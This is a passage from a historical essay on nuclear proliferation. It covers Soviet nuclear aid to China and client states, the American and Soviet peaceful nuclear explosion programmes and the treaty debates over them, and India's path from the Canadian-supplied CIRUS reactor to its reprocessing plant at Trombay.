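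On 26 September 1969 Nixon met alone with Golda Meir, by then prime minister. No record of the conversation has surfaced in either country. Later documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggest that she promised not to test, declare or display a nuclear weapon, and that he agreed to end American pressure. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the lower-level officials who arranged them. In June one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit. The IAEA has inspected the small American reactor at Soreq since the mid-1960s but has never inspected Dimona.

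## Soviet help to China, Eastern Europe and client states

In October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a complete nuclear industry and a sample atomic bomb. Soviet leaders soon regretted the promise. They never delivered the bomb, and they sold reactors to later customers on much stricter terms.

### The offer of January 1955

Soviet nuclear aid began with an offer much like Eisenhower's. On 17 January 1955, less than a year after Molotov warned Dulles that exported reactors would make plutonium, the Soviet government announced that it would give China and several East European countries experimental reactors, particle accelerators and fissile material. The first American agreement, with Turkey, followed in June.

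China's leaders wanted a bomb from the start. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, recounts that Mao Zedong told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1954 that he was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that China was already under Soviet nuclear protection and should spend its money on economic development, but he offered a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet announcement, Mao and his colleagues secretly approved a weapons programme. In a speech at a cabinet meeting on 31 January, the premier, Zhou Enlai, welcomed the Soviet offer of peaceful nuclear help, said it was "not very hard to master atomic weapons" and announced a national petition against their use.

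In March 1956 eleven communist countries, including China and North Korea, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. The institute had the most powerful accelerator of its kind in the world, and its rules gave all members access to the results. Its research was in basic physics rather than weapons design, but Wang Ganchang, its vice-director until early 1960, later helped lead China's weapons work.

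### China's civilian reactor

In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to build a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of accelerator, at Tuoli, outside Beijing. Both were working by June 1958. The reactor ran at 7 megawatts. A heavy-water reactor of that size makes less than 2 kg of plutonium a year even on natural uranium, so China would have needed more than four years to accumulate 8 kg. Soviet specialists helped the Chinese extract a small amount of plutonium.

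The reactor was more useful for training. Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of the head of the Soviet bomb project, arrived in May 1957 with a dozen specialists to teach people how to work with enriched uranium and plutonium. Meng Gefei, who headed the Chinese institute, recalled that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the second figure probably includes other staff. The Chinese government also expanded the nuclear programme itself, ordering the transfer of almost 7,000 officials, technicians and workers to it in April 1956, along with more than 3,000 new graduates.

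Soviet geologists helped China find uranium under a January 1955 agreement that let China meet its own needs before selling the surplus to Moscow.

According to the memoirs of Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing, the Chinese repeatedly said that their main purpose was to learn how to make material for a bomb, and the Soviet side did not respond. Until 1957 Soviet officials avoided any mention of weapons in the documents they supplied. They seem to have hoped that China would settle for civilian help.

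### The accord of October 1957

The agreement that China and the Soviet Union signed on 15 October 1957 was explicitly military. The Soviet Union would supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and enough uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, to start production. It would also supply missiles and help design a test site. An additional agreement in September 1958 detailed the industrial projects, which were due to be completed in 1959 or 1960.

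Estimates of how many Soviet nuclear specialists worked in China range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, according to a former Chinese vice-minister. Moscow limited what they could say. Weapon scientists who lectured in Beijing in 1958 could discuss only a 1951 Soviet bomb, and each could cover only the part he had been responsible for. Some specialists had no instructions about what was secret, so they repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers. Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from China, but Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration.

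### Why Khrushchev gave so much and then stopped

Shen and Xia attribute Khrushchev's generosity to his weakness at home. In 1954 he was competing to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao's support. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by Molotov and others to remove him. In early July he sent a colleague to China to ask for Mao's backing, which he got. In June, Arkhipov had answered a Chinese request for help with bombs and missiles by saying he needed instructions. When the Chinese asked again in July, Moscow agreed within weeks.

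The timing fits well but is circumstantial evidence. Soviet policy had already begun to soften after Mao helped Moscow through the crises in Poland and Hungary in late 1956, and in March 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply two sample missiles. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), suggested that Soviet planners also needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this, because in July 1956 the Soviet government itself proposed to withdraw its investment from the Chinese mines. Moscow got some diplomatic help in return for its aid. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, while it worked on its own bomb.

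Relations worsened in the summer of 1958. In August China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government of Taiwan, without consulting its ally. Khrushchev had to declare publicly that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China, risking a war with the United States that he had not chosen. During the fighting the Chinese recovered an unexploded American air-to-air missile. They put off Soviet requests to examine it, and when they handed it over months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing.

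Mao's remarks about nuclear war are a weaker explanation for the decline in Soviet help than China's shelling of Jinmen. In November 1957 he told a conference in Moscow that if half of mankind died in such a war, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. This shocked Khrushchev, but Soviet help continued without interruption for most of the following year. Soviet officials had also heard a similar claim in early 1955, when, according to a history published by the Wilson Center, China's ambassador told them that his country could withstand 100 million casualties. The shelling was more alarming because it was an action that might have drawn the Soviet Union into a war.

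Soviet officials delayed the sample bomb for months by objecting to the building where the Chinese would store it. According to a Russian oral history, the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway wagons while officials waited for an order. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery because Western governments might discover the transfer and abandon the talks on a nuclear test ban. The leadership promised to reconsider in two years and argued that China could not use the design data before then because it had no fissile material.

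The suspension was at first a warning. Khrushchev approved more military specialists for China that September, but after he quarrelled with Mao in October, Soviet officials slowed deliveries. By 23 August 1960 all the nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the bomb a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and cost Moscow its leverage.

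### What China had to finish alone

Of the 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help with, nine were complete by September 1960. Designs were finished or nearly finished for 16, and equipment supplies for 13. Another nine closed for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

Enrichment was the most important unfinished task. Soviet specialists were still installing equipment at the plant in Lanzhou, in north-western China, when Moscow ordered them to leave in July 1960. They had not taught the Chinese to make the porous barriers that separate the uranium isotopes, and Chinese engineers also had to make their own uranium hexafluoride. Planners had decided in April to put enriched uranium ahead of plutonium, chiefly because construction of the plutonium complex was going slowly, according to TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*. The Chinese got the Lanzhou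 plant working and designed a weapon without the promised model, as Lewis and Xue describe. Lanzhou produced its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, and China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow. They are probably right about the date, but they don't show that China would never have built a bomb without Soviet help. Mao had said in 1955 that it could succeed alone, and it also had scientists trained in other countries. Qian Sanqiang, the leading organiser of Chinese nuclear research, had worked in Paris for more than ten years with the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum.

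The civilian reactor at Tuoli supplied none of the material for China's first bomb, but the reactor and related courses trained many of the people who built the programme. The enrichment equipment came under an agreement to make weapons, as did the reprocessing plant that France sold to Israel. China is therefore a good example of a supplier's civilian help leading to requests for something more dangerous, but a poor example of a country secretly diverting a civilian programme.

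### Power stations without plutonium

The Soviet Union wrote its later contracts so that customers would depend on it for fuel. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, dates the strict Soviet export policy from 1958. That seems slightly early, because Soviet specialists were installing enrichment equipment in China until 1960, though no other country received anything comparable.

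From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union sold 440-megawatt light-water power reactors to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Finland. *Nuclear Power in the Soviet Bloc* (Davey 1982), a study for the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, found no sign that any of the East European customers made its own fuel. The Soviet Union enriched the uranium, made the fuel and required its return after use. Each reactor produced roughly 100 kg of plutonium a year, or about 12 of the IAEA's significant quantities, but the owner was supposed to keep it only while the used fuel cooled.

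Czechoslovakia and Romania were exceptions. Czechoslovakia had begun building a heavy-water power reactor with Soviet help in the 1950s, but it worked badly and closed after an accident in 1977. Romania turned to Canada for heavy-water reactors.

Davey thought that the experience with China "must have been sobering" and was probably a major reason for the fuel rules. He had no Soviet documents to prove it, and noted that controlling fuel was also profitable and gave Moscow political influence. Soviet planners also expected to need the plutonium for breeder reactors. The policy may have lasted because all of these motives favored it.

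The Soviet policy of taking back used fuel worked less well in practice. Moscow had promised East Germany in 1972 that it would collect used fuel after two years of cooling. When the first shipment from the Greifswald station was due in 1978, Moscow had no suitable railway wagons, and by early 1979 the East Germans feared that full storage pools would stop them refuelling. The Soviet reprocessing plant in the Urals was also running slowly. In December 1978 the Soviet energy minister told customers to provide at least five years of storage, which meant that several hundred kilograms of plutonium could accumulate at a single station. The delay weakened the policy but did not defeat it, because the customers had no reprocessing plants to separate the plutonium. According to NTI's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel*, most of the Soviet-era return contracts expired in the mid-1990s.

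The historian Sonja Schmid asks in her essay *Nuclear Colonization?* (2011) whether Moscow was running an empire through its reactors. The description fits the fuel supply, because Soviet or Soviet-dominated companies controlled East European uranium mining and a customer that quarrelled with Moscow could lose its electricity. It fits the reactors less well, because Czechoslovakia became the manufacturer of the 440-megawatt model for the whole bloc and Hungary successfully pressed for a safer version. Finland had wanted a Western reactor but yielded to Soviet political pressure, then redesigned the station and added Western safety equipment. Time's *Energy* reported that the Finns called the result "Eastinghouse", after the American manufacturer Westinghouse.

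### Research reactors for client states

The Soviet government was less careful with small reactors, which it gave mainly for political reasons. Aleksey Lebedev, an official at the Russian nuclear fuel exporter, says so in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies from the Institute* and adds that many of the reactors went to developing countries with unstable political and economic systems.

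| Country | Site | Agreement | Start-up | Heat output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Inshas | 1956 | 1961 | 2 megawatts |
| North Korea | Yongbyon | 1959 | 1965 | 2 megawatts, later 8 |
| Iraq | Tuwaitha | 1959 | 1967 | 2 megawatts, later 5 |
| Libya | Tajura | 1975 | 1981 | 10 megawatts |

All four reactors used ordinary water, unlike the one China had received, and any of them would have needed decades to make 8 kg of plutonium. The first three began with fuel enriched to about 10%, half the original American limit. But the Soviet Union later sent highly enriched fuel to Libya and Iraq. In 1990, Iraq planned to use its stock in a bomb.

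The Soviet Union eventually built research reactors in 17 countries, and much of their fuel stayed there until Russia began a return programme with American support in the 2000s. By 2006 the programme had recovered 228 kg of highly enriched uranium from nine countries, according to Bellona's *From Ukraine peace plans to Kazakh uranium* (2006). By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for at most nine bombs. The Soviet exports were therefore small compared with the Chinese enrichment plant, but they spread weapon material to places where thieves might have reached it.

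Libya's deal shows how far the rules had changed since 1957. Libya ratified the NPT in May 1975, days before the agreement on the reactor became public. Potter notes that it was slow to accept IAEA safeguards, doing so only in 1980, though still before the reactor started. The two governments discussed a nuclear power station for years but never built it. In 2004, after Libya had given up its weapons programme, the IAEA reported that Libyan scientists had secretly irradiated small uranium samples at Tajura in the 1980s and separated a tiny amount of plutonium, which inspectors had missed. Libya's serious attempt at a bomb relied on centrifuge technology from a Pakistani smuggling network.

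### North Korea's own reactor

North Korea is the strongest case for the view that Soviet training spread the bomb. Its scientists began studying at Dubna in 1956, and several hundred trained in the Soviet Union over the following decades. Soviet engineers built the research centre at Yongbyon, where the reactor ran for twelve years before the IAEA began inspecting it in 1977. North Korean engineers raised the reactor's power themselves.

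Soviet officials distrusted the North Korean government and refused its requests for a nuclear power station in the 1970s. North Korea then built its own reactor at Yongbyon, which started in 1986. The reactor used graphite instead of heavy water and ran on natural uranium, which the country could mine itself. It could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. It closely resembled the published design of Britain's first nuclear power station, and the reprocessing plant beside it resembled Eurochemic's in Belgium. The Soviet Union did not supply either plant, but Soviet teachers had helped train engineers who could build working plants from such publications.

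In 1985, Moscow tried to regain some control by offering North Korea power reactors if it joined the NPT. North Korea joined that December but delayed inspections until 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed and the plan for the power reactors had failed. IAEA inspectors then found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The offer of power reactors had persuaded North Korea to join the treaty, but it could not restrain a government that already had a reactor outside Soviet control.

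### Soviet and American conditions compared

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Used fuel from research reactors | Return required under the early leases | Much of it left abroad until the 2000s |
| Used fuel from power reactors | Usually stayed with the customer | Return required |
| Enrichment of research-reactor fuel | Up to 20%, then about 90% from 1958 | About 10% at first, later up to 80% |
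| Inspection | American rights from 1955, later the IAEA | None in China; IAEA in client states, often years after start-up |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No plants, but much published reprocessing chemistry | Help to China until 1960, then no plants for anyone |

The American terms were clearly safer in the 1950s, but by the 1970s the Soviet terms for power stations were stricter. The economist Robert Campbell, in *Soviet Energy Technologies* (1980), judged Moscow more cautious about the spread of weapons than most Western governments. It was less cautious when it wanted a customer's friendship. In 1976, two years after India's first nuclear test, it agreed to sell India about 200 tonnes of heavy water. Soviet officials supported full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, but according to Potter they would not demand them unless other suppliers did the same.

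The Soviet Union could insist on the return of power-reactor fuel because the state owned the whole industry, wanted the plutonium and sold mostly to governments that could not easily buy elsewhere. American companies, by contrast, had to compete for customers. In 1956, however, the Soviet government had opposed a fuel-return rule for the IAEA.

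## Peaceful nuclear explosions, 1957–1996

The United States and the Soviet Union also offered to set off peaceful nuclear explosions for other countries' engineering projects, but neither wanted those countries to set off their own. The American programme began in 1957 and the Soviet one in 1965. Both countries hoped to use the explosions to dig canals and reservoirs and to free trapped oil and gas. Few of the projects worked well enough to repeat, but the idea gave other governments a civilian reason to develop a nuclear explosive.

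The Soviet Union used peaceful nuclear explosions as an excuse for its atomic program before anyone had tried them. In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, Andrei Vyshinsky told the United Nations that his country was not stockpiling atomic bombs but "blowing up mountains, changing the course of rivers, irrigating deserts". It had done none of these things, and Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, calls the claim overblown rhetoric.

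### Project Plowshare

The American programme was called Plowshare, after the biblical phrase about beating swords into ploughshares. The US Department of Energy (2022) dates its public launch to 6 June 1958 and lists dams, harbours, canals, highways and railways among the works proposed. Its leading promoters were Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and his colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, argues that they promoted it partly to prevent a ban on nuclear tests. Some officials in the State Department and elsewhere warned that it would give other countries a pretext for building weapons, but they lost the argument. Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet delegate at the second Geneva conference, called the programme a "cover" for more bomb tests. The laboratories clearly had an interest in testing,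 but they may also have believed in the engineering, and gas companies later joined some of the experiments.

Excavation looked like the most economical use of peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission priced a 2-megaton explosive at about $600,000, according to Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). The equivalent amount of TNT would have cost some $200 million. The first excavation plan, for a harbour in northern Alaska, was dropped in 1962. That July the 104-kiloton Sedan test in Nevada, nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, left a crater about 390 metres across and 100 metres deep. Its fallout reached several states, according to HistoryNet.

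The programme's next goal was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. President Johnson appointed a commission to study it in 1965, and Plowshare carried out five more crater tests in Nevada. But as Physics Today's *Peaceful nuclear explosives* explains, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Blasting a canal through a narrow isthmus with nuclear explosives would almost certainly have done so. In December 1968 the Schooner test released radioactivity outside the test site. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the government approved no crater tests after that. The canal commission reported in December 1970, and Plowshare soon gave up excavation projects.

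Gas extraction lasted longer. Some gas lies in rock so dense that it hardly flows, and an explosion deep underground can crack the rock. Plowshare and its industrial partners tried this three times.

| Test | Place and date | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy | New Mexico, December 1967 | 29 kilotons |
| Rulison | Colorado, September 1969 | 40 kilotons |
| Rio Blanco | Colorado, May 1973 | Three explosives of 33 kilotons each |

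All three produced significantly more gas than ordinary wells nearby. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the explosions had made. Plowshare's scientists calculated that commercial use would give the public a radiation dose of less than 1% of natural background, but by the early 1970s few Americans would accept any radioactivity in a product they used at home. The economics were also poor. Nordyke, who had worked at Livermore, writes that the method could pay only if companies treated hundreds of wells over several decades, which they were unwilling to do while public opposition was growing. The government closed Plowshare in 1977 after twelve field experiments, none of which led to a commercial project.

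### The Soviet explosions

The Soviet programme was about ten times larger. Between 1965 and 1988 it carried out 122 explosions at 115 sites, many of them far from any weapons test site. Nordyke's count is as follows.

| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Sounding the Earth's crust with seismic waves | 39 |
| Making underground storage caverns | 25 |
| Increasing oil and gas production | 21 |
| Producing very heavy elements for research | 13 |
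| Digging reservoirs, canals and dams | 10 |
| Putting out gas-well fires | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

The first explosion, on 15 January 1965, was the best known. Engineers buried a 140-kiloton explosive in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan, and it made a crater 408 metres across. Spring meltwater filled the crater and a second basin behind its rim, which together held about 16 million cubic metres. Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, is said to have been the first to swim in the lake. About a fifth of the explosion's radioactivity escaped into the air, and American and Japanese monitors detected it over Japan. The United States suspected a failed weapons test and asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the 1963 treaty. The Soviet Union replied that too little had leaked for any to cross the border. Soviet planners saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs,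 but Chagan was the only one they put to use. Local cattle still drank from it in the 1990s, when radiation on the crater's rim was more than a hundred times the natural level.

An even larger plan was a canal to carry water from the Pechora River, which flows north to the Arctic, south into the Volga and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Soviet scientists proposed to dig 65 km of it with several hundred nuclear explosives, at a half or a third of the usual cost. They tested the method in February 1971 with three 15-kiloton explosives in the wet soil at the southern end of the route. The explosions made a trench 700 metres long, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested. The government dropped the canal in the mid-1980s, mainly because Soviet scientists and officials had come to fear the environmental effects of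 moving so much water.

Contained explosions, which leave the surface mostly intact, were more successful. In 1966 and 1967 engineers closed several runaway gas wells by setting off nuclear explosives deep underground nearby. Seismic soundings gave geologists data on the crust and upper mantle across much of the country, and the gas industry stored liquid fuel in some of the caverns the explosions created. At one oilfield in the southern Urals, production rose to about 40% above earlier projections.

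Later assessments of the Soviet explosions are mixed. Russia's atomic energy ministry reports natural radiation levels around most of the sites Nordyke describes, but it was judging its own programme. Independent reports describe contamination at an oilfield near Perm, where two explosions in 1969 raised production by half or more. Radioactive caesium and strontium were appearing in nearby wells by 1978, and the contamination spread to about 65 wells over the next ten years. The ministry confirms that regional refineries will not take oil from the site. The American explosions had likewise increased gas production but left the gas hard to sell.

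The programme ended in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear explosions in support of a worldwide test ban.

### Why a civilian explosive is also a weapon

In August 1966 the American delegate Adrian Fisher put the case against civilian explosives to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that was negotiating the NPT. A country without nuclear weapons that developed nuclear explosives "for any purpose", he argued, would inevitably acquire the ability to make weapons. The argument has three premises:

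1. A device that releases enough nuclear energy to dig a canal can also destroy a city.
2. Developing and testing such a device teaches its makers how to build a weapon.
3. Inspectors can check what an explosion was for, but they cannot take that knowledge away.

If all three are true, a treaty that lets a country make civilian nuclear explosives also lets it become able to make the bomb.

Few people disputed the destructive power of a digging charge. The committee's non-aligned members discussed it in private in November 1967, according to a secret record that the Wilson Center published as *25th Meeting of Non-Aligned Group with Discussion on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1967). Jorge Castañeda of Mexico said that the "canister" for a peaceful explosion had a different shape and casing from a weapon but was still no different from a bomb. Colonel Boman of Sweden added that an army could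 use it as a nuclear mine. A device too bulky for a missile would therefore still have military value.

How much a country could learn about weapons from a civilian explosives programme depended partly on what it already knew. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed digging explosives that took most of their energy from fusion and left less radioactive debris, and an American weapon designer might have learned little of military use from them. But Fisher pointed out that excavation was practical only with advanced thermonuclear devices. A newcomer would first have to master simpler explosives, which were too dirty and expensive for digging but good enough for a weapon. Developing devices was a large part of Plowshare's work, and the programme paid for sixteen tests for that purpose in addition to its twelve field experiments.

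Inspectors cannot take back what a country learns from explosions or what its engineers learn abroad. The purpose of an explosion can also be hard to establish. In 1969 and 1970 the Soviet Union set off three large explosions on the Mangyshlak Plateau, east of the Caspian Sea, and described them as experiments in making reservoirs. Nobody is known to have tried to store water there. Russian newspapers later reported that the military had been looking for a place to test megaton weapons. The reports are unconfirmed, but Nordyke finds them consistent with the history of Soviet weapons testing.

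Fisher also argued that no country without nuclear weapons could justify the cost of developing civilian explosives, so the world could hardly believe that a country developing them had only peaceful aims. This argument is less convincing, because governments in the 1960s were investing in many nuclear projects that never paid for themselves, including power reactors. The three premises don't depend on it, because they concern what a country would be able to do, whatever it intended.

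### The objection from Brazil and India

Brazil set out the opposing case most fully. Its delegate, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, said in July 1967 that countries which gave up the technology would accept "an irreversible status of inferiority and dependence". In the same speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Tenth Meeting* (1967), he cited Plowshare as evidence that American business took peaceful explosions seriously. At the private meeting that November, he also quoted an American expert's estimate that the United States alone would need about 1,000 such explosions.

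Silveira did not deny that the technologies were similar, but he argued that if they were, a ban on civilian development would not stop a country that had decided to build weapons. He wanted a binding promise not to make weapons, international inspection to verify it, and security guarantees. Brazil might give up nuclear explosives altogether, but only if every other nation did too and a single international organisation had sole authority to make them.

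In the same speech, Silveira warned that poorer countries could not rely on the nuclear powers' promises, because the political will of a nation "is not stable or steady". The plan has the same weakness, since a country that has promised not to turn its civilian explosives into weapons could also change its mind. A ban cannot stop a determined government, but it does force the government to work in secret or openly break a treaty.

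India agreed with Brazil about the freedom to develop nuclear technology. Its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that real non-proliferation meant all countries stopping production of fissile material for weapons, and that "nobody wants any compensation".

Both governments also had other motives. *NPT@50*, a study of archival documents by the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes that India's appeals to principle masked its pursuit of national interests, at a time when many Indians wanted a response to China's nuclear tests. The minutes of Brazil's National Security Council describe peaceful explosions as "indispensable" for development, and several ministers also wanted to keep the option of using nuclear energy for security.

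The charge of discrimination was nonetheless accurate, because the technical argument applies equally to American and Soviet explosives. Negotiators restricted the other countries because the two powers already had weapons and so gained less from a civilian test, but that doesn't make the restriction fair.

Barletta thinks ambiguity about the purpose of peaceful nuclear explosives caused much of the harm. In Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa, people who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one could support the same explosives programme, because each group could believe what it liked about the programme's purpose. India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion.

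### What the treaties allowed

The NPT banned its non-nuclear members from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would instead make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them without discrimination, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for research and development. The principles the Americans had proposed in March 1967 left the supplier in control of the device throughout. The superpowers' first joint draft of the treaty mentioned sharing these benefits only in its preamble, and Mexico wrote most of the text that made it an obligation.

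Article V addressed the complaint about access to canals and gas, but not Silveira's complaint about exclusion from a whole branch of science and industry. The IAEA held five technical meetings on peaceful explosions between 1970 and 1976, but no country ever received an explosion under the article.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments signed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, was less clear. Article 18 allows members to carry out peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to weapons, as long as they respect Article 1, which bans nuclear weapons, and Article 5, which defines them. The drafters had removed any mention of intention from the definition so that no country could test a weapon under a peaceful pretext, as a delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in March 1967. Mexico therefore held that members could not make their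 own nuclear explosives, while Brazil held that Article 18 gave them the right to do so. Mexico's reading fits the definition better, although under it Article 18 permits little except explosions carried out by a nuclear power. Brazil gave up its claim in 1991, when it and Argentina agreed to ban all nuclear explosive devices because peaceful ones could not then be technically distinguished from military ones.

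In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful. The US Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* sets out the agreement they signed in May 1976 to prevent this, and the American view that there is "no essential distinction" between the technologies of weapons and peaceful explosives. The treaty also limited single peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons. Group explosions could total 1,500 kilotons, a concession to the Soviet canal project, but only if the other side could measure each explosion separately. Tests to develop a new explosive did not count as peaceful and had to take place at weapons test sites. When the treaty came into force in December 1990, neither country still had a peaceful explosions programme.

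The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the distinction between military and civilian nuclear explosions by banning both. China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions during the negotiations but settled for a clause that lets a future review conference consider them. The clause requires that every member agree and that an amendment rule out any military benefit, which no amendment could do if the three premises are right.

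The treaty had still not come into force thirty years later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It needs ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing* (2025). Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the American and Russian governments threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Neither government claimed a civilian purpose.

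## India from the Canadian reactor to the 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had given India as development aid and that used American heavy water. India had promised both governments that it would use the reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes. No other country has relied so directly on civilian exports for its first nuclear test.

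### Bhabha's plan

Homi Bhabha wanted a nuclear programme that no foreign government could shut down. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into nuclear fuel, so he planned to switch to thorium in three stages. Reactors fuelled with natural uranium would generate electricity and make plutonium, breeder reactors would run on the plutonium, and later breeders would run on thorium. Bhabha presented this plan at the second Geneva conference in 1958. It gave India a civilian reason to separate plutonium almost at once, although the breeders were decades away.

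Bhabha pursued self-reliance while buying designs and parts abroad. He had Indian engineers do as much of the building as they could, so that they would need less foreign help next time. India's first reactor, the 1-megawatt Apsara, started up in August 1956. Indian engineers had built it from British drawings, and it ran on imported enriched uranium.

The historian Jayita Sarkar argues in *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022) that Bhabha and the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, deliberately chose technology that could serve both development and defence, and kept its purpose vague. Nehru said in 1947 that India could not neglect atomic energy "because it might be used for war". Bhabha told the 1955 Geneva conference that once many countries had nuclear power, making bombs would be "but a relatively small step". But the evidence for a military plan in the 1950s is indirect. Nehru opposed nuclear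 weapons in public, and in 1954 he was the first national leader to call for a halt to testing. Bhabha's hostility to inspections would have protected a weapons option, but he also objected on political grounds, because controls would fall only on countries that needed help.

### A Canadian gift and American heavy water

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a copy of NRX, the heavy-water research reactor at its Chalk River laboratory, under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design, manufacture and supervision and train the staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a campaign group, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5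 million, far more than any American reactor grant.

The new reactor produced 40 megawatts of heat and started up in July 1960. It became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, with "US" added because the United States supplied the heavy water. Washington agreed to that sale in 1956, and the usual figure is about 19 tonnes. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable written by the deputy head of the American embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test, records the condition that India use the water in connection with research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes". Sarkar links the American deliveries of 1955 and 1956 to a different Indian reactor, but the cable names CIRUS.

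Neither promise came with regular inspections. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, arranged for India to buy nuclear materials without an agreement for cooperation, because India objected to the standard agreement's controls. The American rules on returning used fuel therefore did not apply to CIRUS. In 1956 the United States demanded stricter safeguards from Israel than it had from India before it would help with a heavy-water reactor a quarter as powerful as CIRUS.

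### Why the suppliers accepted promises

When Canada signed, governments were still negotiating the IAEA's statute, so no international inspectorate existed. Canada and the United States could have insisted on their own inspections, but Bhabha would have resisted, and he had other possible suppliers. Britain was already helping him, and France had been working with India on reactor design since the early 1950s. According to Sarkar, Canada's state nuclear company wanted a foothold in India, which had the most advanced programme in the developing world. Strauss hoped the heavy water would be "a first important step in a broader collaboration". India was also the largest non-communist country in Asia and belonged to neither Cold War bloc, so Western governments were eager to please it.

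American officials knew they were taking a risk. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission wrote in their April 1957 progress report that India "appears determined to avoid safeguards". They also listed it among the countries that seemed to be planning their own supplies of nuclear material, free of American influence.

The danger probably looked remote, because in 1956 India could not extract plutonium from used fuel. Canada had more bargaining power than an ordinary seller, since it was paying $9.5 million, more than half the cost of the reactor. It might have lost the project by insisting on inspections, but it would then have saved that money.

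### The plant at Trombay

Bhabha soon sought a reprocessing plant, and in 1959 he bought designs from Vitro International, an American company whose predecessor had worked on the Manhattan Project. Vitro's parent had recently designed a plutonium plant at Hanford for the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Indian designs used the same process. The architect of the new American embassy in New Delhi introduced Bhabha to the company and later designed the plant's façade. Sarkar writes that nobody in Washington was alarmed, because officials did not yet regard reprocessing plants as a proliferation risk.

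Much of the chemistry had been public since the 1955 Geneva conference. Vitro added engineering experience with large plants. Indian engineers then adapted the drawings and built the plant at Trombay, near Bombay, next to CIRUS. They finished it in February 1964 and processed the first used fuel that May.

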